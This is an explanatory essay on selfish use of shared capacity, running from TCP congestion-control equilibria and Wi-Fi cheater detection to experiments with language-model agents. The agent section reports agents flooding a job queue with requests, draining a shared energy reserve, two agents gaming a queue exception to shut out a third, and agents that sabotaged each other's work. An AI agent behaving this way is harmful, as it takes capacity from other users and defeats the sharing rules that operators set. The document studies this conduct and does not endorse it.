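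The type of queue can matter too. *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) cites a 2007 result by Steve Chien and Alistair Sinclair that the equilibria for Reno and Tahoe, an even older version of TCP, could be efficient with drop-tail queues and inefficient with RED. One plausible explanation is that a full drop-tail queue often drops several packets from the same burst, which forces an aggressive Reno sender into its long recovery. RED spreads the losses out, so the sender may avoid that recovery.

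Akella and colleagues concluded that the internet of the past could have remained stable with greedy users but that the internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them, because better loss recovery had removed a penalty that happened to deter greed. They also found that a very simple mechanism at the router could make the equilibria efficient again without tracking each sender.

### CUBIC and BBR

Website operators now choose between two widely used sending rules. A CUBIC sender cuts its data in transit by 30 percent after a packet loss. A sender using BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, instead sets its rate from estimates of the capacity available to it and the shortest round-trip time. The first version of BBR mostly ignores packet loss. Whether that breaks a sharing rule is debatable, since BBR doesn't slow down after a loss, as is customary, but limits its data in transit in another way. The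 incentive to use BBR is clearer, since Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify all cited better throughput when they adopted it, according to Mishra and colleagues. By late 2019, BBR probably carried more than 40 percent of the internet's downstream traffic.

Mishra and colleagues asked whether every sender would eventually switch to BBR. In their model, BBR's share of the bandwidth depends on its limit on data in transit, which is twice the bandwidth-delay product (the amount of data that fits on the path when there is no queue). To measure the delay, a BBR sender cuts its data in transit to four packets every ten seconds, which should let the queue drain. But when CUBIC senders share the queue, some of their packets remain in it, so the BBR sender overestimates the delay and sets its limit too high. Several BBR senders at one bottleneck act roughly like a single large one, so their combined share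 grows slowly as more senders switch, and each gets less.

If the queue can hold three times the bandwidth-delay product and the CUBIC senders all cut back together, the model's equations give the BBR senders about half of the link between them. For ten senders on a link of 100 megabits per second, this works out as follows:

| Senders using BBR | Each BBR sender gets | Each CUBIC sender gets |
|---|---|---|
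| 1 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 25 |

The first sender to switch from CUBIC to BBR gains a lot, but the advantage is gone once five of the ten have switched, when every sender gets 10 megabits per second. If another sender then switches in either direction, it joins a group of six and gets only 8.3. No sender gains by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If the queue can hold ten times the bandwidth-delay product, BBR's combined share falls to about a third, and the equilibrium has three or four BBR senders out of ten.

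A more general argument does not depend on these exact shares. When a few BBR senders compete with many CUBIC senders, each BBR sender gets more than an equal share. When everyone uses BBR, each gets an equal share. As more senders switch to BBR, the average BBR sender's share may stay above an equal share until all have switched, in which case everyone ends up using BBR. Otherwise, it crosses the equal share at some mix of BBR and CUBIC senders, and that mix is an equilibrium.

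Mishra and colleagues tested the model with 50 senders on links of 50 and 100 megabits per second. The equilibria were within the predicted range except when the queues were very deep. They also tried 30 senders with three different round-trip times, which the model does not cover. They still found an equilibrium for every queue size, and the senders that kept CUBIC were always the ones with the shortest round trips.

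Their tests also show that a sender gains little by yielding more than others. Copa, another sending rule, got less than an equal share in every mix with CUBIC, so a sender that cares about throughput has no reason to adopt it. BBR is meant to keep queues shorter, but that doesn't give an individual sender a reason to choose it, because all senders at a bottleneck wait in the same queue. In a test with ten senders, the delay hardly changed until all ten used BBR.

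In a mailing-list discussion of *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* started by Taht (2022), Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers at Google, objected that the paper's model covers only long, steady transfers. When short transfers keep arriving and causing losses, CUBIC senders cut back too often to use their fair share. On a typical home connection with a 30-millisecond round trip and a fair share of 25 megabits per second, this happens if losses come more often than about every two seconds. Cardwell wrote that BBR is meant to withstand such losses, not to beat CUBIC in steady conditions. If he is right, part of what a BBR sender gains is capacity that CUBIC would have left idle, so taking it harms nobody, and the advantage of switching may last longer than the model predicts. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023) argue from experiments that some of the Internet may be heading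 towards BBR dominance.

The second version of Google's BBR reacts more to packet loss than the first. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025) describes earlier modelling work that confirmed this improvement. The same work confirmed that the first version had high loss rates and was unfair to senders that slow down after losses. Mishra and colleagues found that equilibria with the second version generally included more CUBIC senders than those with the first.

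A CUBIC sender has no reason to switch to BBR once enough others use it, so the switching can stop well short of a collapse. The incentive differs in the Wi-Fi game, where a station with a contention window of 31 can quadruple its chance of transmitting in each slot by cutting the window to 7, even if every other station has already done so.

### Why the internet did not collapse

The internet suffered congestion collapse in 1986. Mishra and colleagues say that it has since gone many years without another, probably because the vast majority of traffic used well-understood versions of TCP. If selfishness pays, we still need to explain why people kept using those versions.

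To some extent, senders did stop yielding. CUBIC largely replaced an earlier version called New Reno, partly because it was more aggressive, and operators who cared about throughput had little choice but to adopt it. BBR also spread. Those who could gain by changing their sending rule often did, but the new rules still limited how much data a sender put into the network. The absence of a network collapse is therefore weak evidence that people are unselfish, and we still need to explain why aggressive sending stayed within bounds.

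One explanation is that a few operating system makers set the default congestion control. Most people have never heard of it and run whatever came with their system. Changing it on a home computer would also do little to speed up downloads, because the server sets the rate.

Defaults do much less to restrain the companies that run those servers. Kunze, Rüth and Hohlfeld (2019), in *Congestion Control in the Wild*, note that a few big companies serve most of the internet's content, and that the networks delivering it tune TCP beyond the recommended values. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby*, say that companies increasingly modify congestion control or write their own. These companies may still hold back out of self-interest, because a company that supplies much of the traffic on a link would slow down its own customers by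 overloading it.

Another explanation is that most users would gain little from cheating. Brown and colleagues observe that most transfers finish before congestion control affects them. Video accounts for most of the data, and a video stream needs only a certain rate. Even video game streaming, the most demanding kind, uses 20 to 30 megabits per second at the highest quality, less than many home connections provide. Brown and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement study in which the application or the machines at either end limited more than 60 percent of traffic. A more aggressive sending rule would not help that traffic much.

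The third explanation is that operators isolate customers' traffic from one another. Two transfers compete only if they share part of their path, that part is the bottleneck, and they wait in the same queue. Brown and colleagues argue that this combination is now rare. Many internet providers cap each customer's speed and add capacity between networks early enough to keep those links below 60 to 70 percent of full load. A customer who cheats then mostly takes capacity from their own other programs.

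Isolation is the strongest of these explanations for the present, because it would work even if every user were selfish. But the evidence for it is incomplete, because the speed tests that Brown and colleagues analysed used only CUBIC and BBR and so cannot show how much a more aggressive sender would have gained. Isolation also does not prevent every overload. Many short transfers can overload a link between two networks without any of their sending rules taking effect, and the operators then have to reroute traffic or add capacity. In 2014, for example, Netflix and Comcast settled a dispute over an overloaded link by upgrading it under a commercial agreement.

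Isolation also cannot explain the first years after 1986, when the internet was still mainly a shared research network. Default settings explain that period better. If Akella and colleagues are right, the old method of loss recovery would also have limited the damage from anyone who cheated.

### Agents that can rewrite their own client code

Defaults protect a shared service much less when its users are AI agents. A person who wanted to cheat at congestion control had to understand it, find the setting or change the software, and accept the risk of breaking their connection. A coding agent whose requests are refused can write a new retry loop in seconds as part of its task.

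The companies that train the models may come to set the default for agents, as makers of operating systems did for TCP. If most agents run on a few models trained to wait when a server signals them to, most agents will wait without anyone checking. This default is weaker than one in an operating system because a principal's instructions or the pressure of a task can override it. And if a widely used model tended to retry without pausing, many agents would start doing so at about the same time.

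The explanation that cheating gains little holds for some agents, such as one that makes a few short requests an hour and so has hardly any waiting time to save. But many agents' tasks, unlike a video stream, have no natural limit to what they can use. An agent can run more tests, try more solutions in parallel or download more pages, and its principal may value each of these.

An agent can gain a much larger share of a resource by asking for it more often. Suppose ten agents want a place on a busy machine, and each free place goes to whoever asks next. If each agent asks at random times, once every ten seconds on average, each gets 10 percent of the places. If one agent starts asking once a second, while the other nine together still make 0.9 requests per second, it gets about 53 percent of the places and each of the others gets about 5 percent.

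If all ten ask once a second, each gets 10 percent again, and the machine has to answer ten times as many requests. If one agent went back to asking every ten seconds, it would get only about 1 percent. As in the Wi-Fi game, an agent gains by asking more often whatever the others do, so it has no reason to stop increasing its rate as long as requests are free. The outcome is less drastic than in Wi-Fi because a collision there destroys other senders' transmissions, while a refused request leaves other agents' requests intact. The harm depends on how much of the machine's capacity goes into refusing requests.

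Isolation is the explanation that carries over best to AI agents, because it does not depend on the code an agent runs. A model interface that caps each customer and keeps their requests in separate queues leaves an agent little to gain from rapid retries. This protection fails if a principal can open extra accounts, and it is hard to apply on websites that serve visitors without accounts. It also does not stop agents that share one company's access key from competing with each other for the company's allowance, much as programs in one household compete for its internet connection. The resulting waste falls on the company itself, so it has a reason to coordinate its agents.

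## How AI agents behave when capacity runs short

Language-model agents that share a resource too small for all of them often overload it. Experiments published in 2026 show this with a job queue, simulated servers and an energy reserve. Greed explains few of the results, because many of the agents had no rule to break and some made choices that left them worse off.

### Flooding a job queue

Anthropic's post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the most extreme overload. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that asked the system for a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

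That is about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. One program polling 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests an hour, so ten such programs would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours.

Anthropic describes the experiment briefly and omits the number of agents and runs, the model, the length of a run and the prompt. It also does not state how many jobs the system could have accepted. If the limit was close to 117, the flood wasted requests but hardly any capacity, whereas a limit of several thousand would mean that the flood nearly shut the system down. It is also unclear whether anyone had told the agents to wait between requests. If no one had, rapid polling was a reasonable response to a queue that gives each free place to whoever asks next, and so was not greedy in the sense used here.

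Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity. Agents that run on the same model, with similar software and information, tend to act alike, so if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their copy of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". But incentives could explain the flood equally well. If asking faster gets an agent more places, even agents with very different habits would have a reason to speed up. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on protocols, and expects the result to depend on the agents' prompts and motivations and on how readily the model collaborates. It also expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less uniformly, since they will have different histories and come from different companies.

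### The crowded bar

Other experiments are much better documented, and several use the El Farol Bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. In this problem, people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go, and the bar is crowded.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, by Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson of George Washington University, examines how AI agents compete for a limited shared resource. In each round, three or four agents decided, without communicating, whether to request a unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents knew the number of players and the capacity, and they saw how many requests were made in each of the previous five to ten rounds. Mori and Johnson carried out 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds each.

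In a comparison of model sizes with four agents and two places, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, compared with 53.8 percent for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). All six models are old by late-2026 standards.

As a baseline, Mori and Johnson calculated what would happen if each agent tossed a coin weighted so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one place, each agent goes with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody goes is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one goes is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. That leaves a 7/27 chance of overload, or 25.9 percent. With four agents and two places, the coin is fair. Exactly three agents go in four of the 16 equally likely outcomes and all four go in one, so the chance of overload is 5/16, or 31.25 percent. Both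 groups of models did much worse than these baselines.

The agents were not trying to minimize overloads, though. They gained a point for going when there was room and also for staying away from an overload, and lost a point otherwise. Suppose four agents share two places and the other three each go with probability p. An agent that goes wins if at most one of the others goes, and an agent that stays away wins only if all three go. The two chances are equal when

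(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.65. If all four go with that probability, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and they overload the resource in about 57 percent of rounds.

| Four agents, two places | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Fair coin, average demand equal to capacity | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Equilibrium in which every agent goes with probability 0.65 | 57% |
| Larger models | 73% |

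The smaller models therefore did about as badly as the scoring encourages self-interested players to do, and the larger models did worse. The game also has lopsided equilibria, including one in which three agents go every time and always lose. If one of them stayed away, only two would go, and that agent would lose a point for missing a free place.

Mori and Johnson blame the overloads on similar reasoning, since agents that extrapolate from the same short history tend to make requests at the same time. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for N independent agents. But correlation can't fully explain the overloads, because the larger models' average demand exceeded capacity. An overload requires at least three requests, so their overload rate of 72.5 percent means they averaged at least 3 × 0.725, or about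 2.2, requests per round for two places.

The comparison is weak evidence that larger models cause more overload. The 43 runs differed in the number of agents, the capacity, the model, how randomness entered the choices and the personality each agent was prompted to have, and several of these often changed together. Personality alone made a large difference. In runs with three agents on large models and one place, the overload rate was 25 percent when every agent was cautious, 70 percent when every agent was contrarian, 81 percent when they all expected trends to continue and 89 percent when they were all optimists. A few more optimists among the larger models could produce the whole 18.7-point gap. Mori and Johnson acknowledge this problem, and they give no confidence intervals for the two rates.

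Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent. They sorted all 154 agents by behaviour, and one group of 42 included 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with large models. On average, the members of that group took part in an overload in only 20.6 percent of rounds. But it takes at least three agents to overload two places, so if four agents do so in 72.5 percent of rounds, the average agent takes part in at least 54 percent of rounds. Nineteen agents at about that level would put the group's average above 20.6 percent even if the other 23 never took part. Unless the two figures come from different runs, at least one of them is wrong.

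The scoring also makes this a test of herding more than of greed. An agent cannot profit by going to a full bar, because it loses a point and gets no capacity. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a version in which going is more tempting. An agent that goes earns 10 points if fewer than 70 percent of the agents attend and loses 2 points otherwise, while an agent that stays home always earns 1. Staying home to leave room for the others therefore means giving up a chance at 10 points.

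### Small models and the crossover at half capacity

A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used models small enough to run on a phone or in a car without an internet connection. Seven agents ran on six models, with one model running two of the agents. Each model had between 124 and 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The agents competed for between one and six places under the same scoring as before, but knew neither the capacity nor the number of agents.

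These models did not reason about the game. Each received the recent numbers of requests as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Separate code then added up the probabilities that the model gave to every number within capacity. The sum, f, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also had a disposition d between 0 and 1, and it requested a place with probability

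d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f).

If the forecast chance of room is 0.2, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and goes 20 percent of the time, while an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and goes 80 percent of the time.

Johnson compared five set-ups, ranging from a coin toss weighted to match capacity to a combination of different models, dispositions that changed by trial and error, and groups of like-minded agents. The coin toss caused the least overload when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents. The two most elaborate set-ups did best when there was more room, and they almost never overloaded the resource once it had room for more than 60 percent of the agents. The crossover stayed near one half when Johnson repeated the experiment with 11 and 15 agents.

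Whether the agents cause an overload depends mostly on how the size of their groups compares with the number of places. The seven agents usually settled into two opposed groups of three, with one agent on its own. If all three agents in a group go at once, they overload two places but fit into four. Splitting into groups also keeps all seven from going together, which helps when places are scarce. With 15 agents, adding the groups lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 percent of the agents, and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 percent.

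These groups came from Johnson's code, not from the agents. The code gave each agent a loyalty score and, when the score fell too low, moved the agent to the group whose disposition was closest to its own. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

Johnson also reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails. When seven agents competed for one place, those that followed their forecasts won 84.2 percent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent. An agent wins an overloaded round by holding back, so at least nine in ten of these wins brought the agent no capacity and did not come from greed.

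The title's claim about intelligence goes well beyond what this experiment tested. Between set-ups, Johnson added different models, a rule for adjusting a single number, and groups imposed by code, none of which makes an agent better at reasoning. The coin toss that did best under scarcity uses no language model, and its odds depend on the capacity and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know. Johnson's evidence about more capable models is the earlier comparison with Mori, which did not control for other differences. The practical advice is better supported, because anyone deploying such devices can work out beforehand how many the resource can serve at once.

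### Everyone at the same server

Newer models can also herd, even when it is against their own interest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to complete before a deadline. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could process, it processed a random selection and rejected the rest.

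In one version of the experiment, server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten that A rejected then moved to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting went back to A. Agents that could not see the request counts mostly tried A again after a rejection, and their groups finished sooner.

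In the main test, server A had failed and recovered, but an outdated official status report still listed it as down. Nine agents had one round left and learned that A had just completed a job. Since A could process six jobs and B two, the group could complete eight. Agents on four of the five models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent all or nearly all of their requests to A and completed about six jobs per group. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 147 of their 216 requests to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 jobs per group.

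An agent that cared only about its own job had a good reason to choose B. If the other eight all chose A, it would certainly succeed at B but would have only a six in nine chance at A. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that nine self-interested agents who knew the numbers would each choose A with probability 0.81 and complete 7.29 jobs on average. If nine agents choose independently with the same probability, the highest average they can reach is 7.40. Self-interested agents would therefore have completed about 0.1 fewer jobs than this maximum, while the agents that all chose A completed 1.4 fewer.

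The agents in this test did not know that nine of them were left. Ezaki and colleagues gave that number to agents running on Luna and Haiku, but this did not solve the problem. The Haiku agents chose A every time, whether or not they had the number.

A further test showed that identical information was a large part of the cause. The researchers added an unexplained random number to each agent's prompt. In some groups of nine, all the agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among groups.

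| Jobs completed, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | A different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol agents chose server A about equally often when they shared a number (160 of 216 decisions) and when they received different numbers (158 of 216). With different numbers, the requests for server B were spread across the groups, so more groups used both servers. The numbers worked much like random backoff in Wi-Fi, except that a language model's choice may not depend on the number it receives. Haiku agents chose A whatever number they received, and Luna agents' choices hardly changed.

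Acting alike does no harm if there is enough slack. When only six jobs were left, or when the agents had one more round, the group lost nothing by unanimously choosing A.

### A reserve that regrows

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied a resource that recovers more slowly after overuse, unlike a server, which can serve just as many jobs in the round after it has turned some away. Four agents each managed the electricity of one user, who had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night. An agent could store the surplus in the user's own battery or add it to a shared reserve. At night it could draw on the reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. If the reserve ran out, the user had to buy expensive electricity from the grid.

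Each agent had instructions to keep its own user supplied throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce future capacity for everyone, but no quota or request to conserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had drawn.

A reserve holding S kWh, with a maximum of K, regrew each day by rS(1 − S/K), where r sets the speed. Regrowth is greatest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. Each of the four users was 2.75 kWh short per night, or 11 kWh in total. In the hardest condition, K was 60 and r was 0.611, so the reserve could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh per day. If the slow wear on the reserve's capacity is ignored, the agents could have kept it half full by using a total of 1.83 kWh less per night, or about 0.46 kWh each. Each agent could switch off 3 kWh.

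Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues carried out 180 runs of 24 rounds, with all four agents in a run using GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. When regrowth could match demand, the agents kept the reserve at least half full, or very close to it. In the hardest condition, with the models set to low reasoning effort, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, on average in round 14 with Grok, round 17 with Gemini and round 20 with GPT. They then had to buy electricity from the grid, at least 93 percent of it in the second half of the run, so the agents that had overused the reserve paid for that electricity themselves.

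Higher reasoning effort helped only one of the three models, Gemini. It cut Gemini's shortfall, meaning how far the reserve fell below half full on average over the run, from 46 to 10 percent. The shortfall went from 39 to 46 percent for GPT and from 57.6 to 58.1 percent for Grok, but neither change was statistically significant.

Self-interest alone does not explain the depletion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four agents would do if each cared only about its own supply. The four would preserve the reserve if each weighted every round at 95 percent of the one before. At 90 percent, they would drain it about as badly as the Grok agents did. The models behaved like impatient users, but this does not show that they valued the future less. Planning poorly, misunderstanding how the reserve regrows, or failing to coordinate could lead to the same result.

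The study applies only loosely to shared computers. A processor's full capacity returns as soon as the load stops, but an empty reserve like the one in the study cannot regrow until somebody contributes to it.

### Bids for network capacity

Some experiments have produced restraint instead of overuse. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network link. Each agent paid its bid and received a share of the link proportional to that bid. If two agents each value the whole link at 2, the Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5. Each then gets half the link, worth 1, and gains 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half and gains 0.9.

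Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round converged on the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly and cautiously. They settled on low bids when the prompt explained that lowering bids together would save everyone money and told them to signal cooperation with a low bid, match an opponent who bid low, and punish one who took advantage.

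Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, but the prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment mainly shows that the agents could carry it out. Cooperation failed when the agents saw only the sum of all actions, not each agent's actions. Users of a congested service are usually in that position, since they notice the delay but not who is causing it.

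When both agents bid low, each still gets as much of the link as before, so neither is yielding capacity, and whoever collects the bids loses revenue. A second game resembles congestion more closely. Each of two agents chooses a quantity x and earns 15x − xX, where X is the total quantity, so each unit is worth less the more the two use together. In equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 25. The agents started there, and by the fifth round both had cut back to 3.75, which earned each of them 28.1.

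When the researchers made one agent suddenly take more, the other retaliated by taking more too, then returned to 3.75 once the first had cut back sharply. The agents' restraint weakened towards the end of the game. In the ninth of ten rounds, one agent raised its take to 4.5, and in the last round both played purely for themselves, since nobody could punish them afterwards.

### A queue with an exception

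The behaviour closest to greed involved a rule that let agents change the order of a queue. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up three agents as selfish profit maximizers that queued for one graphics processor in the order A, B, C. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours on the processor cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150 each. An agent started with $180, just enough for the first stage at the low price, and received $500 for completing that stage. After each stage it went to the back of the queue, but it could move one other agent to the front.

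Agent A used this exception after its first stage in four of six trials, but never for B, which was already next in line. When A moved C ahead of B, C could later do the same for A. If the exception was free, the processor tended to serve A, C, A and then C. Their four stages used up all 20 cheap hours, so B could not afford to start. In some trials, A explained that it was "Creating an ally". In others, it expected no extra profit but noted that the move would destabilize its competitors at no cost. When the exception cost $80, A and C cooperated only briefly, and B got a turn.

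The rules allowed all of these moves, but it is fair to say that A and C gamed the queue, because they traded favours to get around its order at B's expense.

In A's defence, Huang and colleagues observed agents gaming a queue that would have left every job unfinished. The three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little time at the low price for any second stage. A second stage at the high price costs $600, and each agent would have had only $500. The alliance completed two of the three jobs, but B lost the first stage and the $500 that it would have had under the queue.

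### Greed, herding or a missing rule

The overloads have different causes, and an operator would need a different remedy for each.

| Experiment | Sharing rule | Did an agent gain by taking more? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: job queue | Not stated | Probably, if places went to whoever asked next | Greed or a missing rule |
| *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* | None | Not during an overload | Herding, with too many requests overall |
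| Johnson: small models | None | Not during an overload | Herding, partly built into the code |
| Ezaki and colleagues: two servers | None | No, the less crowded server was the better choice | Herding |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues: energy reserve | No quota | At first, but it lost later | A missing rule |
| Huang and colleagues: graphics processor | A queue with an exception | Yes | Gaming, close to greed |

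The operator can address herding by giving agents different information or different waiting times. A nightly quota would be the obvious first step for the energy reserve. Detection and penalties make sense only in cases like that of A and C.

None of these researchers reports the most direct test of greed, which would be to clearly tell agents to wait, let them gain by ignoring the instruction, and count how often they ignore it. Agents might not obey. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents with conflicting orders on a shared server sabotaged one another's work.

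Overloads outside the laboratory are harder to classify. Willis and colleagues give the example of crawlers that took down small code-hosting sites. The cause could be greed, herding or a missing rule, depending on whether the sites had published limits and whether each crawler kept to them. An operator who does not know which requests belong to the same crawler would see the same flood of requests in all three cases.

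## Detecting a sender that does not wait its turn

A Wi-Fi station with a contention window of 32 waits a random number of slots from 0 to 31, so one that sends after two slots may have cheated or just been lucky. An honest station waits fewer than eight slots a quarter of the time, and does so three times in a row on average once in 64 tries. Telling cheating from luck therefore requires a longer record. The average of ten honest waits falls more than 10 percent below the expected 15.5 slots about 30 percent of the time. This happens about 5 percent of the time with 100 waits, and less than 0.1 percent of the time with 350.

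Kyasanur and Vaidya (2004), in *Selfish MAC Layer Misbehavior in Wireless Networks*, point out that collecting a long record delays detection and may be impossible when devices move around. ("MAC" stands for medium access control, the rules for who may transmit when.) The observer's record is also imperfect. After a collision, the observer cannot tell which stations transmitted. And if station A is too far from station B to hear it, A keeps counting down while the observer hears B transmitting, so the observer underestimates A's wait.

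### Comparing average waits

Raya and colleagues designed DOMINO to run at the access point, the device that connects a Wi-Fi network to the internet. DOMINO needs no change to the users' devices. It records each user device's traffic for a short period, ten seconds in the simulations, and then runs a series of tests.

Some of these tests check fixed rules. For example, every station must leave the same short pause after a transmission before it resumes its countdown, so the access point can flag one that repeatedly sends sooner. The access point can also detect a station that garbles other stations' messages, because that station has to retransmit much less often than they do. Backoff is harder to check because each station is supposed to wait a random time.

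DOMINO checks backoff by comparing each station's average wait with the access point's. The access point is a suitable comparison because it sends data on the same channel under the same rules, and its operator knows that it doesn't cheat. DOMINO flags a station whose average is below 90 percent of the access point's, or of a calculated average if the access point has sent too little. The operator can change the percentage. Raya and colleagues estimate that an access point with 50 active stations could collect 350 waits from each in ten seconds. Both averages vary by chance, so if each came from 350 waits, an honest station would fall below the 90 percent threshold about 1 percent of the time.

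One of DOMINO's two ways of measuring waits, the actual backoff test, adds up the idle slots between two transmissions from the same station, even if other stations transmitted in between. It skips any period with a collision. The test works if the station always has something to send, because the station then counts down during every idle slot.

The test fails on TCP traffic. TCP's congestion control makes a sender pause between packets, and the access point cannot distinguish these pauses from backoff. A cheater that skips its backoff but often has nothing to send therefore appears to wait its turn. AI agents would cause the same difficulty, because an agent that spends a minute writing code between requests leaves long gaps whether or not it would have waited when told to.

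The consecutive backoff test uses only pairs of transmissions from the same station with no other station's transmission in between, to avoid counting pauses when the station has nothing to send. On a busy channel, another station would almost certainly have transmitted during a long pause. If none did, the first station probably had its next message ready, and the gap was its backoff.

This second test fails when every station always has something to send. A station then gets two transmissions in a row only if its second wait is very short, so the measured waits are short for every station. Suppose eight stations and the access point all use a window of 32. The chance that the other eight senders all stay silent in a given slot is (31/33)⁸, or about 0.61. The formula from Raya and colleagues then gives an average consecutive backoff of about 1.5 slots. A cheater with a window of 16 would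 also average about 1.5, because the other senders would have interrupted nearly all the longer waits.

In simulations with eight stations, each test worked well on the traffic it was meant for but detected almost nothing on the other kind. DOMINO therefore runs both and flags a station that fails either. A third check, on the longest wait in a sample, is only supplementary because a cheater can pass it by waiting a long time once.

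Raya and colleagues also modified the driver of an ordinary network card and built a prototype of the detector. As they shrank the cheater's window, its throughput rose and its average wait fell. The honest station's average wait rose further from the threshold because collisions kept doubling its window.

### A trap for forged acknowledgements

A cheater can also gain bandwidth without shortening its waits, so measuring waits does not reveal this cheating. The cheater jams data the access point is sending to another user, then forges that user's acknowledgement. The access point treats the data as delivered. The distant server never receives the victim's TCP acknowledgement, so it slows down, which leaves more bandwidth for the cheater's own download. In simulations, jamming 30 percent of the victim's data cut the victim's throughput to zero.

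DOMINO sets a trap by sending dummy messages to stations that don't exist. Any acknowledgement must be forged, so even one is grounds for strong suspicion. The access point then checks which station is receiving the most data to work out which one is responsible. A careful cheater might learn which addresses never answer, so Raya and colleagues suggest that the access point also fake some acknowledgements. They also suggest sometimes sending dummy messages at a high rate, because cheaters have more reason to attack busy connections. They expect the trap to work even if it runs only 5 to 10 percent of the time.

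### How long detection takes

*Detecting Selfish Configurations in 802.11 WLANs* (Serrano, Banchs and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test and compares it with DOMINO. Every Wi-Fi message carries a mark that shows whether it is a retransmission. Before a first attempt, an honest station that always has something to send picks its wait from the smallest contention window, with every length equally likely. The test uses the mark to collect the waits before first attempts, then compares their whole distribution, not just the average, with an honest station's.

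Suppose a cheater uses a window of 26 instead of 32. All its waits are below 26 slots, compared with 81 percent of an honest station's. This gap of about 0.19 is the largest between the two distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Serrano and colleagues use, would need about 41 waits for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5 percent level.

The study measured how long each method took to detect 90 percent of cheaters with a false positive rate of 5 percent, meaning that the method wrongly flagged 5 percent of well-behaved stations or agents as greedy.

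| Stations | Cheater's window (honest: 32) | Cheater's throughput relative to the others | Serrano and colleagues | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 | 1.26 | 0.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 5 | 30 | 1.07 | 3.3 s | 11.9 s |
| 10 | 26 | 1.26 | 1.0 s | 12.6 s |
| 10 | 28 | 1.16 | 2.1 s | 30.0 s |
| 10 | 30 | 1.07 | 8.1 s | over 60 s |
| 20 | 26 | 1.25 | 2.4 s | over 60 s |

Small cheats take longest to detect, and having more stations slows detection because each one sends less often. The cheaters in the table are all mild, and a station that quadrupled its chance of sending would stand out much sooner. With ten stations and a decision every second, the new test would have an even chance of detecting a cheater that got about 20 percent more than the others. With a decision every ten seconds, it would almost always detect a cheater that got 10 percent more.

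### Telling the sender how long to wait

Kyasanur and Vaidya remove the uncertainty by having the receiver choose the wait. In the version of Wi-Fi they modify, a sender asks for permission to transmit, the receiver grants it, the sender sends its data, and the receiver acknowledges the data. The receiver draws a random number and includes it in the permission and the acknowledgement, and the sender must wait that many slots before its next request. The receiver counts the idle slots before that request and records a deviation if the count is below 90 percent of the assigned wait.

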